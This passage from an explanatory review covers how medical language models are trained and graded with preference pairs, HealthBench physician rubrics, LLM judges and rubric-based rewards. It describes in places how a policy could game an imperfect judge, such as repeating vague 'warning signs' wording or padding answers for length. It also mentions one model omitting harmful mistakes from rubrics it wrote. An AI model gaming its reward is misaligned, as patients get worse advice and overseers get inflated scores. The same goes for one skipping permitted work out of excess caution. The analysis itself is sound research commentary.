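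Two further steps make the pairs depend on the image and on the policy's weak points. The program searches the training data for another X-ray whose own report matches the model's mistaken one, and reverses the label for that X-ray. The policy then has to use the image, because it cannot do well by always favouring the same text. The researchers also use error insertion again to create new rejected reports, this time changing terms that the policy got right but was unsure about, so that the errors are ones it was close to making.

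Hu and colleagues report that their method scored better on clinical measures than earlier DPO methods on two chest X-ray datasets and a private set of endoscopy images. Models and programs build all the pairs, and the procedure doesn't include a check by a clinician. The sorting step also treats the radiologist's report as complete, so it counts a finding that only the model reported as a fabrication. In the CheXpert sample, about one in five reports that did not mention a pleural effusion belonged to a patient who had one. If such a report were the reference and the policy correctly described the fluid, GPT-4o would delete that description from the preferred version.

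## HealthBench and physician-written criteria graded by a model, 2025

The preference labels of 2023 and 2024 recorded which of two answers was better, but rarely why. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. An LLM judge decides whether a single answer meets each criterion in the rubric. OpenAI made HealthBench for evaluation, but developers soon used similar scores as training rewards.

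### Conversations, criteria and points

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations. The model under test has to write the best possible reply to the user's last message, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). A group of 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 rubric criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark. The conversations cover seven themes: emergency referrals, context seeking (noticing that the user has left out important information), responding under uncertainty, depth of response, communication suited to the user's expertise, global health, and tasks with health data.

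Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Does the Citation Matter?*. A response gains 7 points for meeting the criterion "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 for meeting "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose". In the 3,474 conversations they scored, about 70% of the criteria described content to include and 30% content to avoid.

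Each negative criterion checks that an answer avoids an error, but its wording describes the error. The judge therefore marks the warfarin criterion as "met" when the answer commits the error, and the answer loses points. A judge that marks criteria as "met" too readily will give too much credit on the positive criteria and too many penalties on the negative ones.

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The model receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". Each criterion needs its own request, so this takes many more requests than a pairwise comparison. Agnoli and colleagues needed 41,180 requests to score 3,474 AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results.

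### The scoring formula

An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total it could have earned:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, p_i}{\sum_i \max(p_i, 0)}$$

Here *p_i* is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *m_i* is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Suppose the rubric for the parent with the feverish infant has three criteria: +5 for naming the signs that call for emergency care, +3 for asking the baby's age, and −4 for recommending a cold bath. The highest possible total is 8.

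| Answer | Emergency signs (+5) | Asks age (+3) | Cold bath (−4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, no error | met | met | not met | 8/8 = 100% |
| Complete, with the error | met | met | met | 4/8 = 50% |
| Incomplete, no error | met | not met | not met | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Incomplete, with the error | not met | met | met | −1/8 = −12.5% |

The complete answer with the error earns 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points out of 8. It ranks below the answer that never asks the baby's age but gives no bad advice. That order depends on the weights. If the physician had set the penalty at −2, the answer with the error would have earned 6 points (75%) and ranked higher. *GAPS* (2025), a paper that proposes deriving rubrics from clinical guidelines, criticises HealthBench because physicians set each weight by hand, without a stated reason or any formal link to the strength of the medical evidence.

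HealthBench scores have a zero point, unlike those of a Bradley–Terry reward model, so two dangerous replies to the same question can both score below zero. OpenAI includes negative scores when it averages over conversations, then clips the average to between 0% and 100%. In an OpenAI chart, GPT-4o scores 0.0% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, so its unclipped average may well have been negative. LiveMedBench, one of three benchmarks that Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined in *Are We Grading Properly?*, instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging, so a harmful answer lowers a model's average no more than an empty one does.

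The verdicts on individual criteria can be more useful than the total score. The AI Overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected in September 2026 earned 38.2% of the available points overall, but 54.2% for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness, so omissions were the bigger problem. Where a physician had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it.

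Long lists of criteria also favour longer answers, because a doctor's correct two-sentence reply can easily miss most of 11 criteria. OpenAI had physicians write their own replies to HealthBench conversations, and these scored lower than replies by GPT-4.1 and o3, its best models at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* includes OpenAI's caveat that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers.

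### Testing the judge against physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1's verdicts on 34 consensus criteria, which are general requirements used across many conversations. Each applies only to conversations that several physicians agreed it suited. In the emergency theme, for example, physicians first sorted the conversations by urgency. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), which reuses the physicians' labels, counts 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 cases that depend on facts the user has not given. Under HealthBench's guidance, a reply to one of those 180 is acceptable if it either asks for the crucial facts or explains what to do in each scenario.

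*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives the fullest account of the test data. The data contain 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. For each case, at least two physicians independently marked the criterion as met or not met. In all, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements, and 77% of the labels were "met".

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the physicians by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Agnoli and colleagues later reran the test on a random sample of 3,000 cases. The last two rows of the table, calculated from the 77% share of "met" labels, show what a judge would score without reading the answers.

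| Comparison | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with physicians, OpenAI's test | 0.709 |
| GPT-4.1 with physicians, rerun | 0.707 |
| Physicians with one another, rerun | 0.681 |
| Physicians with one another, range across themes | 0.57–0.73 |
| Random labels, 77% of them "met" | 0.50 |
| "Met" every time | 0.44 |

GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with the physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other. This is a good result for the judge, but the standard was low, since physicians gave different labels in 22.5% of cases. Their disagreement ranged from 19.2% for responding under uncertainty to 30.0% for context seeking, with emergency referrals at 25.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's statement that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model. Those figures are presumably macro F1 too, since physicians gave the same label in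 at least 70% of cases in every theme.

The averages imply that out of 100 cases judged by two physicians, both say "met" in about 66, both say "not met" in about 12, and they split in about 22. This gives an F1 of 0.86 for "met" and 0.52 for "not met", and a macro F1 of 0.69, close to the 0.681 in the rerun. Cohen's kappa is only about 0.38. When one physician finds that an answer fails a criterion, a second physician agrees about half the time, so the human standard is weakest for the verdicts that matter most for safety.

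### Why physicians disagreed

Breaking an answer into criteria was supposed to make judging more objective, but the physicians' disagreement rate was still 22.5%. Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that this was because some physicians are stricter than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty made no clear difference either, as none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties was significant.

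Vague criteria also explain little of the disagreement between physicians. The criterion being judged accounted for 15.8% of the variation in whether an answer passed, because some criteria are harder to meet, but only 4–7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the variation came from particular combinations of answer and criterion, or from chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot show how often physicians would have disagreed with their own earlier verdicts.

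Missing information had the clearest effect. For part of the data, OpenAI's physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in each conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Disagreement among physicians doubled when a question left out relevant information, but was no higher for questions that medicine has not settled. Physicians may have made different assumptions about what was missing. If a parent never gives the child's age, a physician who pictures a six-week-old will want more urgent advice than one who pictures a two-year-old. Clearer conversations should reduce disagreement, though not by much, because the labels in the table explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

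Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 mainly reflects the limit set by physicians' disagreement rather than a fault of the judge. That is plausible, but the average cannot prove it, because two raters can have the same macro F1 and make different mistakes. Physicians might split mostly on borderline answers, while the judge fails some answers that every physician would pass. Telling these apart requires a dependable majority verdict, and 94% of HealthBench's cases had only two physicians, so a split leaves no majority. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a stronger design, in which three senior physicians judged every criterion and the researchers compared each physician with the shared verdict of the other two. A fourth physician decided when those two disagreed.

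### What the test leaves out

OpenAI's test covers only the consensus criteria. Most of a HealthBench score comes from criteria that a physician wrote for a single conversation, which made up 85% of the criteria in Agnoli and colleagues' sample. These may be easier to judge, because checking whether a reply recommends a double dose of warfarin requires only reading the text, while applying a general criterion about factual accuracy requires medical knowledge. OpenAI's test did not measure whether they are easier. The consensus criteria also differentiate poorly between models. On OpenAI's chart, seven of its models scored between 83% and 93% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only these criteria, and between 32% and 60% on the full benchmark. The differences between models therefore come mostly from criteria on which nobody had compared the judge with physicians.

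No one had optimised the test answers against the judge, either, so macro F1 describes how well GPT-4.1 grades ordinary answers. Suppose GPT-4.1 wrongly accepts a vague mention of "warning signs" as a list of emergency symptoms, and only one ordinary answer in 100 contains such a phrase. The error would hardly affect the test result, but in training every answer with the phrase would earn extra reward, so the policy could learn to use it all the time. A judge with a macro F1 of 0.71 on ordinary answers could therefore score much lower on answers from a policy trained against it.

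The comparison with physicians also cannot detect errors that no criterion covers. If an answer invents a drug interaction that the physician did not anticipate, the judge can be right about every criterion and the score will still be too high. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) examined this by inserting hallucinations into o3's answers and scoring both versions with HealthBench's rubrics. The two versions tied less often when rubrics were longer (a correlation of −0.31), but the number of criteria had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the scores separated original answers from altered ones. The additional criteria do not necessarily cover the inserted error.

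### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on clinicians' requests. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations that physicians had held with models about patient care, documentation and research (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, *MDIA*, 2026). At least three physicians reviewed each task, according to OpenMFM's slide deck *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* that about a third of the tasks are deliberate attempts to make the model fail, and that hard cases are 3.5 times as common as in the original pool. GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge. OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length, so that a model gains less by writing more.

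The rubrics are much shorter, with about two criteria per conversation (Dixit and Hosseini count 1,135 in total) compared with a median of 11 in HealthBench. One wrong verdict on a criterion can therefore change half or more of an answer's score.

Some of these criteria combine several requirements. Suppose a criterion worth 6 points requires at least one of three warnings. An answer with one warning gets all 6 points, the same as an answer with all three. If the criterion requires all three, an answer with two gets nothing. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria into separate items with equal shares of the points, then had the same judge regrade the same answers. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered one model's scores on the affected conversations by 8.4 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge and by 15.9 with GPT-5.4. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by 18.9 points.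 Across the whole benchmark, the two effects partly cancelled out, and the ranking of six models stayed the same. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that "at least one" may be what the physician meant. One warning may be enough for a patient, but a policy trained on that criterion would earn no extra reward from it for giving the other two.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco built a multi-agent system for their employer, TietAI, and the same version of it scored 66.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 58.5% with GPT-5. This is surprising because the five models that Dixit and Hosseini compared agreed closely on whether criteria were met, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.88. But even a small share of differing verdicts can move the total by several points if most of them go the same way. The input format also matters. In 115 of the 525 tasks the user asks a follow-up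 question, and the TietAI system lost 5 to 6 points when it saw only the last message.

At launch, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff, scored 59.0%. General-purpose models have since caught up with that product. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean internet company NAVER, reports length-adjusted scores of 59.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8% for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning off. NAVER's own 31-billion-parameter model rose from 42.0% to 59.2% after training that included rewards from a rubric judge. Those two scores were measured with reasoning on and are not adjusted for length.

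## Rubric scores become the training reward, 2025–2026

Two months after HealthBench's release, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, used the same kind of checklist to train a model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, one language model wrote a rubric for each training question and another scored the policy's answers against it. That score was the reward in GRPO.

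*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes using rubric rewards for tasks that have no answer key. It also describes using them alongside answer keys, where they can penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Having physicians write the criteria is expensive, so later developers mostly had language models write them.

### Writing criteria from a reference answer

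Scale AI's medical training set, RaR-Medicine, has 20,166 questions, about half of them on diagnosis. GPT-4o used each question and its reference answer to write a list of weighted criteria, 7.5 per question on average. The prompt required every criterion to be self-contained, so that a reader with no medical training could apply it without looking anything up. This makes it possible to use a cheap judge model, which can check whether an answer states the drug dose given in a criterion even if it couldn't produce the correct dose itself.

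The prompt defined four categories of criteria. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks that an answer must include to be valid, important criteria cover key reasoning, and optional criteria cover style or extra depth. Pitfall criteria describe common mistakes and omissions, and make up 13% of all criteria.

One example question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150. GPT-4o turned this answer into seven criteria, including essential ones for the formula and the 150 mEq recommendation. An answer that recommends a different dose loses the points for that recommendation even if a clinician would accept it, and any error in the reference answer carries over into the reward.

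### From separate verdicts to one reward

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a single number. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides on each criterion separately and a program computes the reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

*w_j* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c_j* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. The team replaced GPT-4o's criterion weights with fixed values of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

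In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the answer and the whole rubric at once and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge then sets the weight of each criterion, and nobody can trace why an answer got a 7 and not a 6. But with 16 sampled answers per question, as in this training, implicit aggregation takes only 16 requests to the judge, compared with about 120 for explicit aggregation.

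The formula works only if all the weights are positive. In the rubric for the parent with the feverish infant, the weights were +5 for the emergency signs, +3 for the baby's age and −4 for a cold bath. A perfect answer earns 8 points, so dividing by the sum of the weights, 4, would give it a score of 200%. The scores below use HealthBench's formula, which avoids this problem.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the parent. Their average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.41, which gives the update weights in the table. The last column shows the weights if the judge overlooks the cold bath in the second answer and scores it 1.0.

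| Answer | Score | Update weight | Update weight after the judge's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency signs and age, no error | 1.000 | +1.23 | +0.82 |
| Emergency signs and age, cold bath | 0.500 | 0.00 | +0.82 |
| Emergency signs only, no error | 0.625 | +0.31 | 0.00 |
| Age only, cold bath | −0.125 | −1.54 | −1.63 |

With correct verdicts, GRPO reinforces the first answer strongly and the third slightly, and suppresses the fourth. It neither reinforces nor suppresses the second, because that answer's score is exactly average. With one wrong verdict, GRPO reinforces the second answer as strongly as the perfect first answer, and the safe but incomplete third answer gets no reinforcement.

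GRPO reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average, so training can reinforce the cold bath even if the judge scores every answer correctly. If the policy had written a second copy of the fourth answer instead of the perfect one, the average would have dropped to 0.22 and the second answer would have received an update weight of +0.81.

A developer can also turn the negative criterion into a positive one, worth +4 for not recommending a cold bath, as long as the wording changes along with the sign. The four scores then become 100%, 67%, 75% and 25%. The update weights stay the same, because GRPO cancels any shift or rescaling that applies to the whole group.

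Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". But they prompted GPT-4o to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which describes the mistake. In the bicarbonate example, an answer meets the pitfall criterion if it fails to mention the risks of rapid correction. If the training data kept that wording, a judge applying it literally would have increased the reward for answers that left out the warning.

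### Medical results against simpler judge rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the trained models on HealthBench. They do not report having clinicians read the trained models' answers.

"Rubrics as Rewards" compared rubrics with two simpler rewards from the same judge. For a direct rating, the judge saw only the question and the answer, which it scored from 1 to 10. For a reference rating, it also saw the reference answer. After training on RaR-Medicine, the policy rewarded with rubrics through implicit aggregation scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than the one trained on direct ratings, and slightly higher than the one trained on reference ratings. Rubrics that used the same four generic criteria for every question, including conciseness and factual correctness,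 worked less well.

In a second experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. This let them compare physicians' criteria with criteria written by OpenAI's o3-mini. All three rubric rewards in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Reference rating | 31.7% |
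| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer accounts for most of the improvement over direct ratings. Showing it to the judge raised the score by 7.8 points without any rubric, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference rating, but a gap of 0.3 points on 1,000 conversations is too small to support that. Criteria from physicians and from o3-mini gave similar results, which is encouraging for anyone who can't afford physicians, though the finding would be more convincing if the test judge had been a different model from the training judge.

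The score was 37.2% with or without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing a useful pitfall requires anticipating the policy's likely mistakes, which often takes clinical experience. The reversed wording may also have contributed to this result.

The team then changed the training judge. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, rubrics raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With the 14-billion-parameter version, they raised it only from 24.9% to 25.0%. Rubrics helped most with the smallest judge, but the benefit did not shrink steadily with size, since they added 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

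### InfiMed-ORBIT: criteria from similar cases

A recorded consultation seldom comes with an ideal reply to the patient's last message. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, therefore gave the rubric writer physicians' criteria from similar cases as examples. These came from the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside HealthBench Hard, which the team reserved for testing. Their system handles each new consultation in four steps:

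1. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meaning, finds the 10 most similar HealthBench conversations. The system keeps the closest three with their full rubrics. It also retrieves 50 individual criteria and keeps the 15 most relevant.
2. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reads the consultation and these examples and writes 5 to 25 new criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. The prompt forbids copying. A negative criterion has to name an observable mistake, and the prompt rules out phrases such as "Fails to" and "Does not".
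3. The untrained policy answers the question eight times, and a judge checks the answers. The system drops questions on which the policy already meets most of the criteria.
4. The system also drops individual criteria that the policy meets too often, since a criterion that every answer meets cannot separate good answers from bad ones.

The first training set had 2,082 consultations and 25,020 criteria, about 12 each. The policy generated eight answers to each question, and each answer's reward was the sum of the points for the criteria it met. The team did not divide this sum by the maximum possible score, a step that would make no difference after GRPO's normalisation. They skipped groups in which all eight answers scored almost the same.

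The two filters saved computing time but did not improve the policy. Without filtering, the policy scored 20.2 on HealthBench Hard, as graded by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Dropping questions with an average pass rate above 75% left 1,403 questions, and the policy trained on them scored 19.7. Lowering the limit to 50% left 701 questions and reduced the score to 14.5. Filtering the criteria gave scores between 17.9 and 19.9. The runs on filtered questions also had fewer training steps, which may explain part of the drop in score.

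The main results used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as the training judge and GPT-4.1 as the test judge. The table gives HealthBench Hard scores for the policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| | Before training | 2,082 consultations | About 28,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 7.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 |
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
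| Instruction following | 45.0 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 |

The policy mainly learned to include more in its answers. Completeness rose far more than accuracy, and communication quality fell by 15 points in the largest run. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to safety-focused criteria, which led the policy to write longer and more defensive answers.

The training judge scores only 13.1 on HealthBench Hard when it answers the questions itself, well below the policy it trained. The policy could surpass the judge because the judge only had to recognise in the answers what DeepSeek-R1 had put into the criteria. The examples probably helped too, since the same group of physicians wrote the criteria for the examples and for the test. Wang and colleagues found few near-duplicate questions between the two sets, but they describe the result as generalisation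 to new questions within a shared rubric framework.

The ORBIT paper also tested a much simpler method, fine-tuning the same policy on answers written by Baichuan-M2, a 32-billion-parameter medical model. On 200 test conversations graded by GPT-4.1, this raised the score by 6.3 points, compared with 11.1 for ORBIT. The difference of 4.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 10.5, so it could be due to chance.

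A physician labelled 60 cases, chosen because several LLM judges had disagreed about them, and considered 90.7% of the generated criteria clinically meaningful. This supports the criteria, but the answers in those cases came from an untrained Qwen3-30B model, and no clinician read the trained policy's answers.

### Changing the judge and changing the criteria

Wang and colleagues trained the same policy with four judges and had GPT-OSS-120B grade every result. They also measured how well each judge's verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's.

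| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-4.1 (kappa) | Policy's score on HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own starting model | 0.235 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.465 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.415 | 17.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (140 training steps, others 200) | 0.585 | 17.2 |

The score nearly doubled even when a model judged its own answers. Larger Qwen judges trained better policies, but a judge's agreement with GPT-4.1 did not predict how well its policy would perform. Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more than Qwen3-30B did, yet trained a clearly worse policy. One possible reason is that kappa, the measure of agreement, counts uniform strictness as an error, although it is harmless in GRPO. The accuracy of Lee and colleagues' reward models had also been a poor guide to policy performance.

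The criteria mattered more than the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote them without retrieved examples, many were generic, such as asking how long the symptoms had lasted, and the policy's score fell from 17.9 to 10.7. In a separate comparison of rubric writers, with GPT-OSS-120B again as the grader, policies scored about 20 with rubrics from DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 12.3 with rubrics from GPT-5-Chat. Wang and colleagues read GPT-5-Chat's rubrics and found that it tended not to list harmful mistakes, such as recommending an anti-inflammatory painkiller to someone with a suspected stomach bleed. They attribute this to its safety training. If they are right, a model trained to avoid harmful content may be a poor choice for writing the criteria that penalise it.

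Physicians' examples may be replaceable. Training with criteria built from the combined output of several models gave a score of 15.6 after 140 steps, compared with 15.3 using HealthBench examples. However, the multi-model criteria cost about $4,000 per 1,000 rubrics, instead of $50.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took this multi-model approach much further, with a dataset of about 110,000 questions from five fields, 27% of them medical. The team, led from the carmaker Li Auto, produced the criteria in three stages. First, a model writes criteria for a question using a sample answer, which keeps them close to what real answers contain. Next, the system merges criteria from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so that one model's criteria can cover what another's miss. Finally, a model compares two of the best available answers and adds criteria that distinguish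 exceptional answers from excellent ones. For the feverish infant, the first two stages might produce a criterion about naming the emergency signs, and the last might add one about how to take a baby's temperature accurately.

Like ORBIT's filters, the last stage is meant to stop a policy's answers from all getting the same score. RubricHub's medical questions have more than 30 criteria on average, and even Qwen3-235B, a strong model, scores only about 0.6 out of 1 across the whole dataset.

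Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the highest-scoring answers from several models, then trained it by reinforcement learning with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Qwen3-14B's HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3. They compare this with a score of 67.2 for GPT-5 published elsewhere, so the claim that a 14-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 holds only if the same judge scored both models under the same conditions.

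Their other comparisons are more informative because they kept the policy fixed. Using RaR-Medicine's original criteria gave a HealthBench score of 47.7, and rewriting the criteria for the same questions with RubricHub's method raised it to 62.1. Replacing a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-OSS-120B raised the score only from 60.3 to 66.2. As in ORBIT, improving the criteria raised the score more than improving the judge. However, much of the HealthBench score depends on completeness, and a policy trained on 30 detailed criteria per question is rewarded more for complete answers than one trained on seven or eight. Part of the 14-point gain may therefore come from training that more closely resembles the test.

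### Variance-aware rewards for heart questions

RubricHub and ORBIT adjusted the questions and criteria so that answers would get different scores. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oklahoma instead worked on the formula that converts rubric results into a reward. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, they recalculated the rewards for 6,000 training answers under several formulas. A pass-or-fail reward, which requires an answer to meet every positive criterion and avoid every negative one, gave points to only 21 answers (0.35%), which would leave GRPO almost no differences in reward to learn from. Formulas with partial credit gave points to 62%.

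They trained Qwen3-14B on the heart-related questions in RaR-Medicine, using half for fine-tuning and half for GRPO. Their best reward was:

$$r = 20\,\hat{s}^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right), \qquad \hat{s} = \max(0,\; s^{+} - 0.5\,s^{-})$$

Here *s⁺* is the share of available positive points the answer earned, *s⁻* is the share of possible penalties it incurred, and *n* is the number of criteria. For the complete reply that recommends a cold bath, *s⁺* and *s⁻* are both 1, so *ŝ* is 0.5 and the reward is 9.4. The same reply without the cold bath would get 21.7. The exponent of 1.2 slightly favours very good answers over middling ones.

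The term in brackets is a bonus for questions with many criteria. All the answers to one question share the same rubric and therefore the same bonus, 8.5% in the example, so the normalisation in Ahmadi and colleagues' version of GRPO cancels it. The bonus therefore can't produce the stronger training signal on difficult questions that they credit it with.

A second formula, called Hybrid, gives up to 15 points in proportion to the criteria met, deducts up to 4.5 for errors, and adds 5 for a perfect answer. Ahmadi and colleagues compared both formulas with the two methods from *Rubrics as Rewards*, using 500 heart-related examples from HealthBench. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and testing.

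| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned only) | 0.362 | 5.4 s |
| Explicit aggregation | 0.396 | 6.2 s |
| Implicit aggregation | 0.412 | 6.2 s |
| Hybrid | 0.498 | 9.7 s |
| With the bonus for many criteria | 0.502 | 9.9 s |

Accuracy here appears to be the share of examples that the judge passed. Ahmadi and colleagues also report that F1 rose from 0.532 to 0.668, but this adds no information because every F1 value in their results equals 2*a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the accuracy. This happens when all the correct labels are "yes".

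The rise from 0.362 to 0.502 is statistically clear, but its cause is less clear, because explicit aggregation also gives partial credit and gained only 0.034. The bonus cancels out, so it cannot explain the gap. Answer length may explain it, since rubrics tend to favour longer answers. The team confirms that the two best policies gave longer responses, and both took almost twice as long per answer as the fine-tuned model on the same hardware. The methods also handled negative criteria differently, with explicit aggregation giving pitfalls a positive weight and the new formulas subtracting points for them. Ahmadi and colleagues' illustrative rubric has a sign problem too. It assigns −2 points to "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions", so a judge that applied it literally would penalise a safe answer.

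This is the only one of these projects known to have had a clinician read the trained policy's answers. One practising clinician, a co-author of the paper, rated 56 answers from the best policy. The clinician rated none from the model before reinforcement learning, so the ratings cannot show whether the rubric reward improved the answers. The clinician found 61% acceptable and 63% ready to give to a patient. Only one answer had a factual error. Awareness of context scored lowest, at 2.6 out of 5, and the most common fault was failing to ask for missing information.

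According to the paper's abstract, fewer than 2% of the answers were unsafe, meaning that one of the 56 was placed in that category. On a separate harm-severity scale, the same clinician rated eight answers (14%) as risking serious or life-threatening harm if a patient acted on them without further medical advice. Five answers missed a needed emergency referral, and four gave false reassurance.

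## Clinicians' judgement built into criteria and judges, 2026

When language models write the criteria as well as apply them, clinicians have little say in what a policy learns. Several projects in 2026 tried to give clinicians more say without asking them to read every answer. Health-SCORE, ClinAlign and ProMedical put clinicians' judgement into the criteria and used a model to apply them. MentalEval, a set of psychiatric judges, learned directly from clinicians' choices between ratings.

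### Condensing physicians' criteria into general ones

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, so a developer can't reuse them for a new question. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) at the US health company Optum condensed some of them into general criteria. They took the criteria for tasks with health data, such as drafting clinical notes or interpreting test results, and used an embedding model to group criteria with similar meanings. One criterion might penalise invented patient details and another invented lab results. Both would fall under the general rule against making up clinical information that the user hasn't reported. After cleaning up the groups by hand, the team had 29 general criteria.

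Not all 29 criteria suit every question. A rule about the layout of clinical notes, for example, is irrelevant to the question from the parent of the feverish infant. An LLM therefore rates each criterion's relevance to the question from 1 to 5, and a program keeps those above a threshold. This leaves 11.5 criteria on average, close to the 10.5 that physicians wrote for each conversation. An answer gains one point for each positive criterion it meets and loses one for each negative criterion, and the normalised total is the reward.

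This scheme discards the physicians' weights, so a response loses one point for harmful advice and gains one for a well-formatted clinical note. The judge also needs more medical knowledge to apply general criteria. For example, one of the 29 requires a correct diagnosis based on the latest guidelines, so the judge has to know them. Another requires combination therapy, which is right for only some patients.

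Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with these rewards. GPT-4.1 graded the trained models using the physicians' original criteria for each test question. On new conversations about health data, training on the 29 general criteria worked about as well as training on the physicians' question-specific ones, and better than training on criteria that GPT-4.1 had written for each question. The general criteria also gave the best results on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of clinical safety and effectiveness with its own expert-written criteria. The team trained each configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

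Including only the relevant criteria in the prompt raised scores on health-data tasks. GPT-5 scored 59.7% with the selected criteria and 48.6% with all 29, while Qwen3-8B scored 34.5% and 5.1% respectively. The policies also had the selected criteria in their prompts during training, so they may have learned partly to follow a checklist rather than to write good answers without one.

The paper describes the method as far cheaper than writing criteria for each question, but gives no cost figure. Much of the saving comes from reusing the work of HealthBench's physicians. A team in a field without similar work to reuse would have to pay for it first.

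### Physicians revise the drafts

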